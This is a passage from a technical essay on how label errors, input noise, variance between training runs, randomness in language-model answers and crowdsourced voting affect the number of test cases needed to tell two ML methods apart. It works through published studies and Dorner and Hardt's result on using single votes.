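| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% | 4.4 |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% | 11.7 |

With clean training labels, the gap is too small for this test set to detect. The gap's confidence interval suggests that the two methods disagree on about 17% of questions, so a tester would need about 16,000 questions to detect a 0.9-point gap with 80% power. Training on 40% wrong labels makes the methods much easier to tell apart, and about 310 questions would be enough even if they never made a mistake on the same question.

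Slower learning seems to explain the wider gap at 20% random errors. Judging by its learning curve for clean data, each method was as accurate with the noisy rows as it would have been with about 1,100 clean ones. Laya's lead is larger when there are fewer rows, rising from 5.1 points when both methods had 987 clean rows to 21.1 points when they had 143. Random errors can therefore favour a method that learns quickly, even if they reduce the useful data by the same share for every method.

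Methods can also differ in how closely they fit individual wrong labels. Cormack and Kołcz compared 17 spam filters, all trained on the volunteers' error-prone labels. Two were versions of the same algorithm, a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between spam and legitimate mail. A setting called C determines how heavily the algorithm penalises training messages on the wrong side of the boundary. With C at 100, the boundary fits nearly every training message, including the mislabelled ones, while with C at 0.1 (stronger regularisation), more messages can fall on the wrong side. Measured against the organisers' careful labels, the version with C at 100 came last, with an error rate of 5.99%, and the version with C at 0.1 came first, with 1.82%.

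A tester could detect a gap that large with about 350 messages. Cormack and Kołcz did not train the two versions on clean labels, so the gap under those conditions is unknown. They do note that online support vector machines had been among the most accurate filters on carefully labelled mail. A developer who chose a filter from those earlier results and then trained it on users' reports could have ended up with the worst of the 17.

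Human errors in image labels produced a clearer reversal. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three paid workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They then trained the same network with many methods and tested it on the original test set. The methods included Peer Loss, which changes how mistakes are counted during training, and Co-teaching+, in which two networks each select examples that look correctly labelled for the other to train on.

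| Training labels | Share wrong | Peer Loss | Co-teaching+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 93.99% | 92.41% | +1.58 |
| Most common answer of three workers | 9% | 90.75% | 90.61% | +0.14 |
| One worker | 17% | 89.06% | 89.70% | −0.64 |
| A wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40% | 82.00% | 83.26% | −1.26 |

About 2,000 test images are enough to detect the gap after training on the original labels, by Wang's rule of thumb. If the true gap at 9% wrong labels is 0.14 points, a tester would need about 340,000. The accuracies are averages of five runs, and a difference of 0.14 points could easily be chance. The order of the two methods reversed at 17% wrong labels, and it also reversed with the labels from each of the other two workers.

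### Random errors and human errors

According to the Laya study, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) showed that image networks could still learn when wrong labels outnumbered right ones, even when the errors favoured easily confused classes, though they needed more training data. Learning would be impossible in a two-class task, because most labels would be wrong. With ten classes and random errors, the right class can be the most common label for a kind of image even if only 20% of the labels are right.

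Wei and colleagues later found that the errors people make can do more harm than random errors at the same rate. They made artificial labels that confused each pair of classes as often as the human labellers had, but picked the mislabelled images at random. With ordinary training, accuracy was 4 to 6 points lower on the human labels than on the artificial ones for most of the label sets, and 9 points lower for the set with 40% errors. The human labellers tended to mislabel ambiguous images, and the network memorised those errors more readily.

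The size of this effect depends on the method. Divide-Mix, which sets aside suspicious labels and learns from those images without them, was almost equally accurate with human and artificial errors. Another method, ELR, did slightly better with human errors than with artificial ones. At 40% errors, Divide-Mix's lead over ordinary training was 14.9 points with human errors and 6.2 with artificial ones. A researcher who compares methods only on artificial noise may therefore misjudge the gap between them. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the difference between human and artificial errors was much smaller for most methods.

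*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) accepts that human errors are harder for image networks than artificial ones, and proposes a way to simulate them. Evidence from text is mixed. *NoisywikiHow* (2023), which uses how-to articles, reports that models generalise much better under real errors than under artificial ones at the same rate. An earlier spam study by Sculley and Cormack concluded that real users' errors harm filters more than random ones do. Cormack and Kołcz later disputed this, arguing that errors in the test labels had distorted the result and that the filters do about equally well with both.

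### Differences between training runs

Even with identical data and settings, two training runs of a neural network produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. A tester who wants to compare training methods, and not just two finished models, has to allow for this. Suppose the tester trains each method k times and scores every run on the same n cases. Let s be the standard deviation of the gap in true accuracy from one pair of runs to the next. Averaging over the runs gives a measured gap with variance

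s²/k + d/n

where d is the disagreement rate as before. The first term comes from chance in training and the second from chance in which cases the test contains. For 80% power, this variance must be no more than δ²/7.85, which gives

n = d / (δ²/7.85 − s²/k)

If s²/k is at least δ²/7.85, no number of test cases is enough. The table applies the formula to a true gap of 1 point and a disagreement rate of 5%. If runs did not vary, 3,900 cases would be enough for these values.

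| Runs of each method | Cases needed if s = 0.5 points | Cases needed if s = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 208,000 | impossible |
| 3 | 11,300 | impossible |
| 5 | 6,500 | impossible |
| 8 | 5,200 | 208,000 |
| 10 | 4,900 | 18,200 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 6,500 |

With s at 0.5 points, adding a third run helps far more than any realistic increase in the number of test cases. With s at 1 point, the tester needs at least eight runs. The minimum number of runs is 7.85 × s²/δ², so halving the true gap quadruples both the runs and the cases needed. The formula slightly overestimates what is needed when k is greater than 1, because some disagreements arise by chance in a particular run and partly average out.

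Most researchers would measure s by training a model several times and calculating the standard deviation of its test scores, but Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, shows that this overstates how much the models really differ. Over 60,000 long training runs on CIFAR-10, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Nearly all of that came from borderline test images that each run got right or wrong independently, and a run that did well on half of the test images did hardly better than average on the other half. After subtracting the spread that these independent results would produce, Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Using 0.15 as s in the formula would count the chance variation on individual test images twice.

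For a stable training procedure like this, one run of each method is usually enough to detect a 1-point gap. Some procedures are much less stable. When Jordan adapted the language model BERT-large to MRPC, a sentence-matching task, true accuracy varied by an estimated 2.08 points between runs. If two methods each varied this much, s would be 2.9 points, and detecting a 1-point gap would take at least 68 runs of each.

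*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an intermediate case. When a language model was adapted repeatedly with only the random seed changed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that people usually quote. At that ratio, even an infinitely large test set would reduce the total error in a single run's score by only about a tenth.

Wrong training labels can make a stable procedure unstable. Wei and colleagues ran each method five times. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the scores from ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.11 points. This rose to 0.38 with 9% human errors and 1.55 with 40% errors. With the labels of the three single workers, it was 0.65, 1.79 and 0.61. At an accuracy of 85% on 10,000 test images, independent chance errors on individual images can account for a standard deviation of at most 0.36 points. Much of this variation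 must therefore come from differences between the trained models.

Mislabelled training cases increase the number of runs needed to compare ordinary training with Forward T, a method that adjusts for estimated confusion rates between classes. With the original labels, the standard deviation of the gap between the two methods is about 0.16 points, and one run of each is enough to detect a 1-point gap. With the first worker's labels, the standard deviation is about 0.82 points, and the tester needs six runs of each, or somewhat fewer after a correction like Jordan's.

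Noise doesn't always have this effect. Divide-Mix varied by no more than 0.2 points with any of the single workers' labels. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training varied by 0.74 points with the original labels and 0.66 with 40% human errors. A standard deviation from five runs is also imprecise, so the figure of 1.79 may reflect one unlucky run.

The Laya study suggests one reason why noise might increase the variation between runs. Four runs on all 2,818 clean rows had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but two runs on 1,413 rows differed by 1.1 points and two on 564 rows by 2.3. If wrong labels act like a loss of training data, they should also make results vary more. The study didn't test this, because it ran each noisy setting only once.

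### A direct test

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) measured how noise in the training labels changes the difference between two methods of choosing which cases to label: random sampling and uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases closest to the model's current boundary between the classes. Labels for these cases should be the most informative, but annotators may also be most likely to get them wrong.

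Uy used three two-class datasets (breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals) and a simple model, logistic regression. Each method began with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more. Uy made up to 30% of the labels in the pool wrong, either at random or more often on hard cases, and left the test labels unchanged. Uy repeated every comparison 100 times and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, over the whole course of learning.

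With clean labels, uncertainty sampling led by 1.77 points on the tumours, 1.45 on the banknotes and 1.09 on the telescope signals. Its average lead did not fall below zero at any error rate. On the tumour data, errors on hard cases reduced the lead by 0.84 to 1.26 points more than random errors did at each of the six error rates from 2.5% to 20%. Uy found no significant difference between the two kinds of error on the other two datasets.

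Uncertainty sampling might suffer from hard-case errors because it collects more wrong labels, or because a wrong label near the boundary does more damage. Uy tested the second explanation by raising the random error rate until both kinds of noise gave the method about the same share of wrong labels. Hard-case errors then did no significant extra damage, and on the telescope data they did less harm than random ones at two error rates. These artificial errors depend on how difficult each case was for a different model, so they may not fall where human annotators would make mistakes.

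Each of Uy's repetitions used a new training pool and a new test set, so the variation between repetitions includes both terms of the variance formula. Judging by the confidence intervals for clean labels, the lead varied by about 1.6 points between repetitions on the tumour data and 3.2 on the telescope data. Detecting the average lead with 80% power would take about 7 repetitions on the tumour data and nearly 70 on the telescope data.

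The choice of score mattered as much as the noise. On the clean telescope data, after 120 labels, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling by 1.12 points in balanced accuracy. But when Uy set the threshold to accept at most 1% of background events, uncertainty sampling found 3.2 points fewer of the real signals.

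## Noise in the inputs and randomness in the answers

A damaged input can change a method's answer, whereas a wrong label changes only how the tester marks it. If a technician photographs an infected cell out of focus, the label "infected" is still right, but classifier A or B may now miss the parasite. Corrupting the inputs can therefore widen or narrow the true gap between the methods. A test on blurred images measures the gap the tester wants to know only if clinics will be taking blurred photographs.

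### A simple model of noisy inputs

Suppose each method gives every cell a score, and gets the cell right when the score is above zero. Across cells, the scores follow a normal curve with variance 1 and mean s, the method's signal strength. The method's accuracy is then Φ(s), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. Blurring the images adds random noise of variance τ² to the scores. Variances add, so the total is 1 + τ², and

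accuracy = Φ(s/√(1 + τ²))

The table applies this to two nearly perfect methods with s = 2.33 and s = 2.05. The last column assumes that both methods receive the same corrupted images and that their scores are otherwise independent.

| Noise variance τ² | Accuracies | Gap in points | Unpaired: cases per method | Paired: cases shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% and 98.0% | 1.0 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
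| 1 | 95.0% and 92.6% | 2.4 | 1,600 | 1,260 |
| 3 | 87.8% and 84.7% | 3.1 | 2,000 | 1,040 |
| 15 | 72.0% and 69.6% | 2.4 | 5,600 | 1,340 |
| 99 | 59.2% and 58.1% | 1.1 | 32,000 | 2,950 |

Without noise, most cells are so easy that both methods get them right. Moderate noise makes some of these cells hard enough that the stronger method gets them right more often. The accuracy gap between the methods triples at τ² = 3, but each answer also becomes less predictable, so an unpaired comparison needs only slightly fewer cases than it does without noise. Heavy noise pushes both methods towards 50% accuracy, and the number of cases needed for an unpaired comparison then grows roughly in proportion to 1 + τ². In this model, noise makes an unpaired comparison of two similar methods easier only if their accuracy without noise is above about 94%. Random label errors, by contrast, always shrink the gap.

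The model assumes that the noise is normal, adds the same variance to both methods' scores and doesn't shift them in either direction. It also assumes two possible answers, so a method with no signal is right half the time. Real damage may remove a feature that only one method relies on. If blurring adds a variance of 3 to the better method's scores but only 1 to the other's, their accuracies become 87.8% and 92.6%, which reverses their order. Testing on a larger set of images blurred in the same way would only confirm the reversed order.

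### The same corrupted inputs for both methods

A tester who adds noise should give both methods the same corrupted copies. If an image is unreadable, both methods are then likely to fail on it, and the case scores 0. If the tester blurs the images separately for each method, A may get an unreadable copy of a cell and B a readable one, which creates a disagreement unrelated to the methods' quality. At τ² = 3, the two methods in the table disagree on 12.5% of cases with shared noise and 23.7% with separate noise. With separate noise, the paired comparison is no better than the unpaired one and needs 2,000 cases, compared with 1,040 with shared noise. The savings from sharing noise are a best case, because real methods don't respond identically to the same damage.

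Pairing also helps measure how much a model's performance drops when its inputs are corrupted. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares each model's answers on clean images with its answers on corrupted copies. For digital corruptions, the paired difference had about a third of the unpaired variance, which makes the standard error about 40% smaller. For images recaptured under extreme conditions, the reduction was less than 10%.

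### Measured effects of noisy inputs

Noise can turn one valid input into another. In *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (Weiss, 1995), the program C4.5 learned decision trees from artificial cases with five yes-or-no attributes. In one task, the right answer depended on whether the number of yeses was odd or even. Weiss flipped each attribute of the test cases with 5% probability. An odd number of flips changes the right answer, and this happens in 20.5% of cases, so even a perfectly learned rule is wrong that often. The measured error rate was 20.6% when all attribute patterns were equally common. For a paired comparison, this noise has the same effect as mislabelling 20.5% of the cases at random, which gives a noise multiplier of about 2.9.

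When Weiss corrupted the training inputs instead, the trees mainly lost accuracy on rare cases. Suppose the pattern 11111 is a hundred times as common as 01111. If 2% of the attributes flip, copies of 11111 corrupted into 01111 will outnumber genuine examples of 01111, and the tree may learn the wrong answer for that pattern. With 5% noise in the training inputs only, C4.5 learned the odd-or-even rule perfectly when all patterns were equally common, but it misclassified 6.3% of cases when some patterns were rare. With the same noise in the training and test inputs, its error rate ranged from 15.5% on the most common patterns to 36.0% on the rarest.

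Wrong training labels did less damage. On a second task, where the answer was the value held by most of the five attributes, making 30% of the training labels wrong led to no errors on the common patterns and a 10% error rate on the rarest. The 1,000 training cases covered only 32 patterns, so correct labels usually outnumbered wrong ones for each pattern. These experiments suggest that a method whose advantage lies in rare cases could lose it when the training inputs are noisy, but they don't measure a gap between methods because Weiss tested only one learner.

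Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, found that the effect of low-quality training data depended on the model. They tested fifteen algorithms on tables of real data, adding errors such as missing values, inaccurate entries and inconsistent spellings to the training data, the test data or both. Missing values caused problems in classification, regression and clustering, the three kinds of task they studied. They added one kind of error at a time, so their results may not carry over to tables with several kinds at once.

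Language models are sensitive to small changes in how a question is written. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions in ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typos or extra quotation marks. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in points, under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level changes, such as typos | Padding, such as quotation marks | Paraphrasing |
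|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered the two Qwen models' accuracies by similar amounts, but padding lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 11 points more than the larger model's. These differences only roughly indicate how the gap between the models shifts, because the most harmful change may not be the same for both.

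Romanou and colleagues also found that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, even a swap of two neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. When the prompts contained no worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to a few such swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, a much larger change in order. Each result comes from a single run, so some swaps between closely matched models may be due to chance in their answers.

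If every question uses the same format, and that format happens to suit one model, adding more questions will not remove the resulting bias. Using several formats reduces this risk. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends at least three phrasings of each question, but notes that the number of questions affects precision most.

### Randomness in the answers

A language model usually chooses each word at random from the likely continuations, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely word, rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change the output. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two such runs on a task from SWE-bench Verified. The first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) of the model's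 reasoning were identical. The model then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and fixed the bug only in the second.

The variation between runs is largest on small benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, reports three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, but on a 100-question test the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. The same randomness per question would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point on 1,000 questions.

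To include this randomness in a paired comparison, suppose each method makes K attempts at each of n cases. On any one case, each method has some chance of success. Let V be the variance between cases, meaning how much the difference between the two methods' chances varies from case to case. Let W be the variance between attempts. A method whose chance of success on a case is p contributes p(1 − p) to W, which is averaged over cases and added up over the two methods. The measured gap then has variance

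(V + W/K) / n

With one attempt per case, V + W equals d − δ², the variance in the paired formula. For 80% power the tester needs

n = 7.85 × (V + W/K) / δ²

Miller derives a more general version that allows a different number of attempts for each method. More attempts reduce only the second term, so the tester always needs at least 7.85 × V/δ² cases. Unlimited attempts can reduce the number of cases by a factor of at most 1 + W/V.

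### When more attempts help

Repeated attempts reduce the uncertainty in a comparison between two models much more than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Most of the uncertainty in a model's score therefore came from the choice of problems, and even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Comparing two models on the same problems cancels much of the variation between problems but none of the randomness in the models' attempts, which repeated attempts can reduce.

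The results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini show how large this effect could be. By Zhou and colleagues' estimates, W is 0.096 for this pair. They do not report how strongly the two models' chances of success correlate across problems, but if the correlation were 0.9, V would be 0.039. The table gives the number of problems needed to detect a true gap of 5 points.

| Attempts per problem by each model | Problems needed |
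|---|---|
| 1 | 425 |
| 10 | 154 |
| Unlimited | 124 |

Under this assumption, 99 problems are too few to detect a 5-point gap reliably, however often the models try them. If the correlation were only 0.5, V would be 0.196, and unlimited attempts would reduce the number of problems needed by only a third.

Wang's measurements suggest that high correlations are common. In most of the comparisons, the variance between attempts (W) was larger than the variance between cases (V). On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, V was typically less than a quarter of W, so unlimited attempts could cut the number of cases needed to a fifth or less. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, V was only about a thirty-sixth of W. Averaging 36 attempts per case would reduce the smallest detectable gap to about a quarter of its original size.

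These two parts of the variance also determine how small a gap repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified can detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. This calculation counts only the randomness between attempts, so it applies only to conclusions about those 500 tasks. Conclusions about similar tasks in general also depend on V. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that W is about 0.225. If V is a quarter of W, the smallest detectable gap is about 3 points even with unlimited runs. If V is a thirty-sixth of W, the smallest detectable gap is 1.4 points with 36 runs and 1 point with unlimited runs.

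Random label errors in a task with two possible answers raise the minimum number of cases by about the usual factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

### Choosing between attempts and cases

If new cases take no extra effort to obtain, the tester should use as many as possible and let each method try each case once. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one agent makes 400 attempts in total and results vary five times as much between tasks as between attempts, measured by variance. Trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than trying 10 tasks 40 times each. Extra attempts at each task become useful when the tester runs out of new tasks.

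New cases are often expensive, though, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of attempts for a single model, and the same calculation works for a pair:

K = √(W × cost of a case / (V × cost of an attempt))

Here the cost of an attempt covers one try by each method. In the GPT-4.1 example with a correlation of 0.9, the best K is about 5 if a new problem costs ten times as much as an attempt. A tester can estimate V and W from a pilot with two or three attempts per case.

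Counting repeated attempts at a problem as new cases overstates the precision of the results. Zhou and colleagues show that treating five attempts at each of 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the confidence interval for a model's score about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models on their leaderboard were not significant.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeated attempts. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of the model's score on a single question is 1/4, the sum of 1/6 from randomness between attempts and 1/12 from differences between questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always wrong if it was below. The total variance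 is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, which repeated attempts can't reduce. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance was between questions at temperature 0.2 and between attempts at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

Averaging over attempts measures how often a method succeeds on a single try, which may not be what matters in use. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another a 90% chance. If users take the most common of many answers, and correct answers can be recognised as equivalent, both models will be right on practically every question. A tester who expects people to use the models this way should score the most common answer instead.

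Testers can also save attempts by repeating only the cases that need it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned attempts at each, the method cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreements between runs to set the width of the confidence interval. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the median reduction in interval width was 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling on the same budget of 1,100 outputs per model.

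## Crowdsourced labels: one vote on many cases or several on few

Many test labels come from crowdsourcing, where testers pay people online a small fee for each answer. These annotators make mistakes, so testers often ask several of them about each case and use the most common answer, called the majority vote. With money for 9,000 votes, a tester could label 9,000 blood cells once each or 3,000 cells three times each. Three votes per cell give more accurate labels but a third as many cases, which usually makes it harder to tell two methods apart.

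Suppose each vote on a two-answer case is right with probability q, independently of the other votes and of the two methods. If a single vote is used as the label, the label error rate ε is 1 − q, and the noise multiplier 1/(1 − 2ε)² becomes 1/(2q − 1)². A case with one vote is therefore worth (2q − 1)² of a case with a perfect label, or 0.36 when q = 0.8.

A majority of three is right if all three votes are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). At q = 0.8 these add up to 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. The case now counts as (2 × 0.896 − 1)² = 0.63 of a perfectly labelled one, but it used three votes, so each vote contributed only 0.21. The table extends this to more votes and gives the number needed to tell classifiers A and B apart with 80% power.

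| Votes per cell | Majority labels that are right | Worth of a cell | Worth per vote | Cells needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 10,900 | 10,900 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 6,200 | 18,700 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.78 | 0.16 | 5,000 | 25,100 |
| 11 | 98.8% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 4,100 | 45,200 |

For a fixed number of votes, labeling more cases once is better than labeling fewer cases three times, whatever the annotators' accuracy q. Going from one vote to three multiplies 2q − 1 by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5. The value of a case is proportional to the square of 2q − 1, so it rises by a factor of at most 2.25, while the number of votes triples.

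Some of this loss comes from majority voting, which treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous vote. A tester can avoid that part by scoring each method by the share of votes that agree with it. With m votes per case, each vote is then worth (2q − 1)²/(1 + (m − 1)(2q − 1)²). At q = 0.6, three votes per case are worth 0.037 each when scored this way and 0.029 each under majority voting, compared with 0.040 for single votes. At q = 0.8, the two scoring methods give almost the same worth per vote. The remaining loss is unavoidable because more votes on the same case can't reduce the random variation in which cases were sampled.

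### Dorner and Hardt's theorem

The calculation above relies on the normal approximation and a small gap. Dorner and Hardt prove a more general result for tasks with two answers. In their model, the tester draws cases at random, asks an odd number m of randomly chosen annotators about each one, and uses the majority answer as the label. The tester then picks the method that agrees with more of the labels. On every case, an annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Dorner and Hardt show that, for a large enough budget of votes, the tester is most likely to pick the better method with one annotator per case (m = 1).

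The tester in this model doesn't look at the methods' answers before buying votes. A tester who already has those answers could save money by buying votes only for the cases where the two methods differ.

The proof uses the same scores of +1, −1 and 0 as the paired comparison, with +1 for a win by the better method. Dorner and Hardt write ϵ for the true gap, which is δ here. If p is the accuracy of the worse method, and the methods and annotators all make mistakes independently, the probabilities are

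+1: p(1 − p − δ) + qδ

−1: p(1 − p − δ) + (1 − q)δ

The average score is the difference between the two methods' measured accuracies, (2q − 1)δ. For majority labels, q is the probability that the majority is right. The better method wins if the scores add up to more than zero, so a tie counts as a failure. With p = 0.8, δ = 0.01 and q = 0.8 for a single vote, the normal approximation gives the better method a 65% chance of winning if the tester collects one vote on each of 1,500 cases, and 61% if the tester collects three votes on each of 500.

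Dorner and Hardt first tried Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random scores can stray. It says that the chance of failing to pick the better method after n cases is at most

exp(−n × (average score)² / 2)

This limit is lower for single votes than for majority votes, but that doesn't prove that the chance itself is lower. For classifiers A and B, 10,000 votes at q = 0.8 give a limit of 84% with single votes and 90% with majority votes of three. By the normal approximation, the actual chances are about 0.4% and 2%. The limits are so loose because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that 95% of cells score 0. Limits this loose could be in a different order from the actual chances.

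Cramér's theorem solves this problem by giving the exact rate at which the chance of failure shrinks as the number of cases grows. If x, y and z are the probabilities of scoring +1, −1 and 0, the chance shrinks in the long run like

(z + 2√(xy))ⁿ

For A and B, each additional vote lowers the chance of failure by about 0.036% of its current value with one vote per case and by 0.021% with three votes per case. Even a small difference in these rates means that one vote per case has the lower chance of failure once the budget is large enough.

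The rest of the proof shows that single votes have the faster rate whatever the accuracies. Dorner and Hardt start with votes that are coin tosses. A majority of coin tosses is still a coin toss, so the chance of failure doesn't shrink towards zero with either approach, and the two rates are equal. They then show that single votes have the faster rate as soon as q exceeds 0.5, and that the gap keeps growing as q rises to 1.

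Cramér's theorem also gives useful guarantees for small benchmarks. Suppose the best model is 85% accurate, all its rivals are 75% accurate, and 75% of votes are right. With 1,500 cases and one vote on each, the bound from the theorem guarantees at least a 95% chance of finding the best of 17 models. If the tester instead uses three votes per case, the guarantee holds for only three models. Hoeffding's inequality can't give this guarantee even for two models.

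### Assumptions and exceptions

Some cases are harder than others, both for real annotators and for the methods. Dorner and Hardt make two assumptions to cover this. One is that labels are at least as accurate on the better method's wins as on the worse method's, which rules out the reversals described earlier.

The other assumption concerns variation in difficulty within each group of wins. Majority voting helps less when annotators' accuracy varies from case to case. In an extreme example, annotators are always right on 60% of cells and toss a coin on the other 40%. A single vote is right 80% of the time, and so is a majority of three, because a majority of coin tosses is no more accurate than a single toss. As before, let b be the share of cases that only the better method gets right and c the share that only the worse method gets right. Variation in difficulty lowers the accuracy of majority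 labels in each group, and Dorner and Hardt assume that b times the loss on the better method's wins is at least c times the loss on the worse method's wins. Otherwise, majority voting could help the better method by leaving more errors where the worse method should win.

Cramér's theorem applies in the limit, so the proof doesn't establish how large the budget must be. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that single votes are best at any size, and they checked this numerically in nearly five billion settings. They varied five accuracies between 50% and 100% in steps of about one percentage point, used between 1 and 1,001 majority-labelled cases, and compared single votes with three or eleven votes per case. Where the assumptions held, single votes were never worse, apart from differences of about one part in a trillion that they attribute to rounding. Single votes still did better in two thirds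 of the settings when labels were less accurate on the better method's wins.

In the remaining third, repeated votes can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a reversal, labels were right on 70% of B's wins and 95% of A's, so A appeared to lead by 0.6 points although B was 1 point better. With five votes per cell, B appears to lead by 0.03 points, and with eleven, by 0.5 points. This improvement requires each annotator to have an independent 70% chance of recognising the young parasites in B's wins. If 30% of these parasites are invisible to every annotator, more votes won't correct their labels.

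Dorner and Hardt name two other exceptions. The first is when a tester wants to know a method's exact error rate. If 80% of votes are right, a classifier that misclassifies 10% of cells appears to misclassify 26% with single votes, 18% with three votes per cell and 11% with eleven. Correcting these figures requires an accurate estimate of q. The second exception is when new cases are expensive to produce.

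They also suggest that collecting votes more cleverly might make repeated votes more competitive. For example, a tester could buy two votes per case and add a third only if they differ. This gives the same labels as always buying three but takes an average of only 2 + 2q(1 − q) votes per case, or 2.32 at q = 0.8. The worth per vote rises from 0.21 to 0.27, which is still below the 0.36 of single votes. By the same approximation, the worth per vote under this scheme is at most 90% of that of single votes for any q.

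The theorem does not cover tasks with more than two possible answers, but a simple argument covers tasks with so many possible answers that a wrong label matches neither method's answer. A case in such a task is worth about the probability that its label is right. The most common answer among m votes can be right only if at least one vote is right. The probability of that is at most mq, where q is the probability that a single vote is right, so m votes on one case are never worth more than one vote on each of m cases. Multiple-choice questions with a few options remain an open problem, partly because the most common answer may have less than half the votes.

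### When cases are expensive

For photographs of cells, an extra case costs almost nothing. A benchmark of exam questions needs someone to write each question, and a coding benchmark needs someone to set up the software for each task. Suppose producing a case costs as much as h votes. A case with m votes then costs h + m, and the tester should choose the m that gives the most worth for this price. Three votes beat one at q = 0.8 when

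0.627/(h + 3) > 0.36/(h + 1)

which is true when h is more than about 1.7. The table gives the thresholds for other levels of accuracy.

| Votes that are right | Three votes beat one if a case costs more than | Five votes beat three if a case costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 votes | 0.8 votes |
| 70% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 21 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 77 |

Suppose a yes-or-no exam question costs as much to write as eight votes, and 80% of votes are right. A budget equal to 10,000 votes pays for about 1,110 questions with one vote each, which are worth 400 perfectly labelled questions. The same budget could instead pay for 770 questions with five votes each, worth about 600. With seven votes per question, the worth falls to 580. The tester loses little by using slightly more or fewer votes per question than the best number.

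If the tester buys a third vote only when the first two disagree, repeated votes become worthwhile at a lower cost per case. At q = 0.8, this scheme beats single votes when a case costs more than about 0.8 times as much as a vote.

The cost of a case should include everything the tester pays for it, such as running the methods on it. An AI agent may take hours over a coding task, so several votes can be justified even if the task itself came free from a public software project. If no more cases exist, adding votes is the only way to improve the comparison. On the 500-case benchmark described earlier, the smallest detectable gap is 5 points with perfect labels and 8.3 points with single votes that are right 80% of the time. Three votes per case reduce the gap to 6.3 points, and five reduce it to 5.7.

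Questions with many possible answers need fewer votes because wrong labels do less damage. If 80% of votes are right and no two wrong votes agree, three votes per question beat one only when writing a question takes more than about 11.5 times as much work as a vote. A vote on a research-level mathematics problem is an independent attempt to solve it, which may take nearly as long as writing the problem, so by this calculation one vote would be enough for ranking methods. The tester may still want more votes to find out how many problems a method really solves.

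### Annotators of unequal skill

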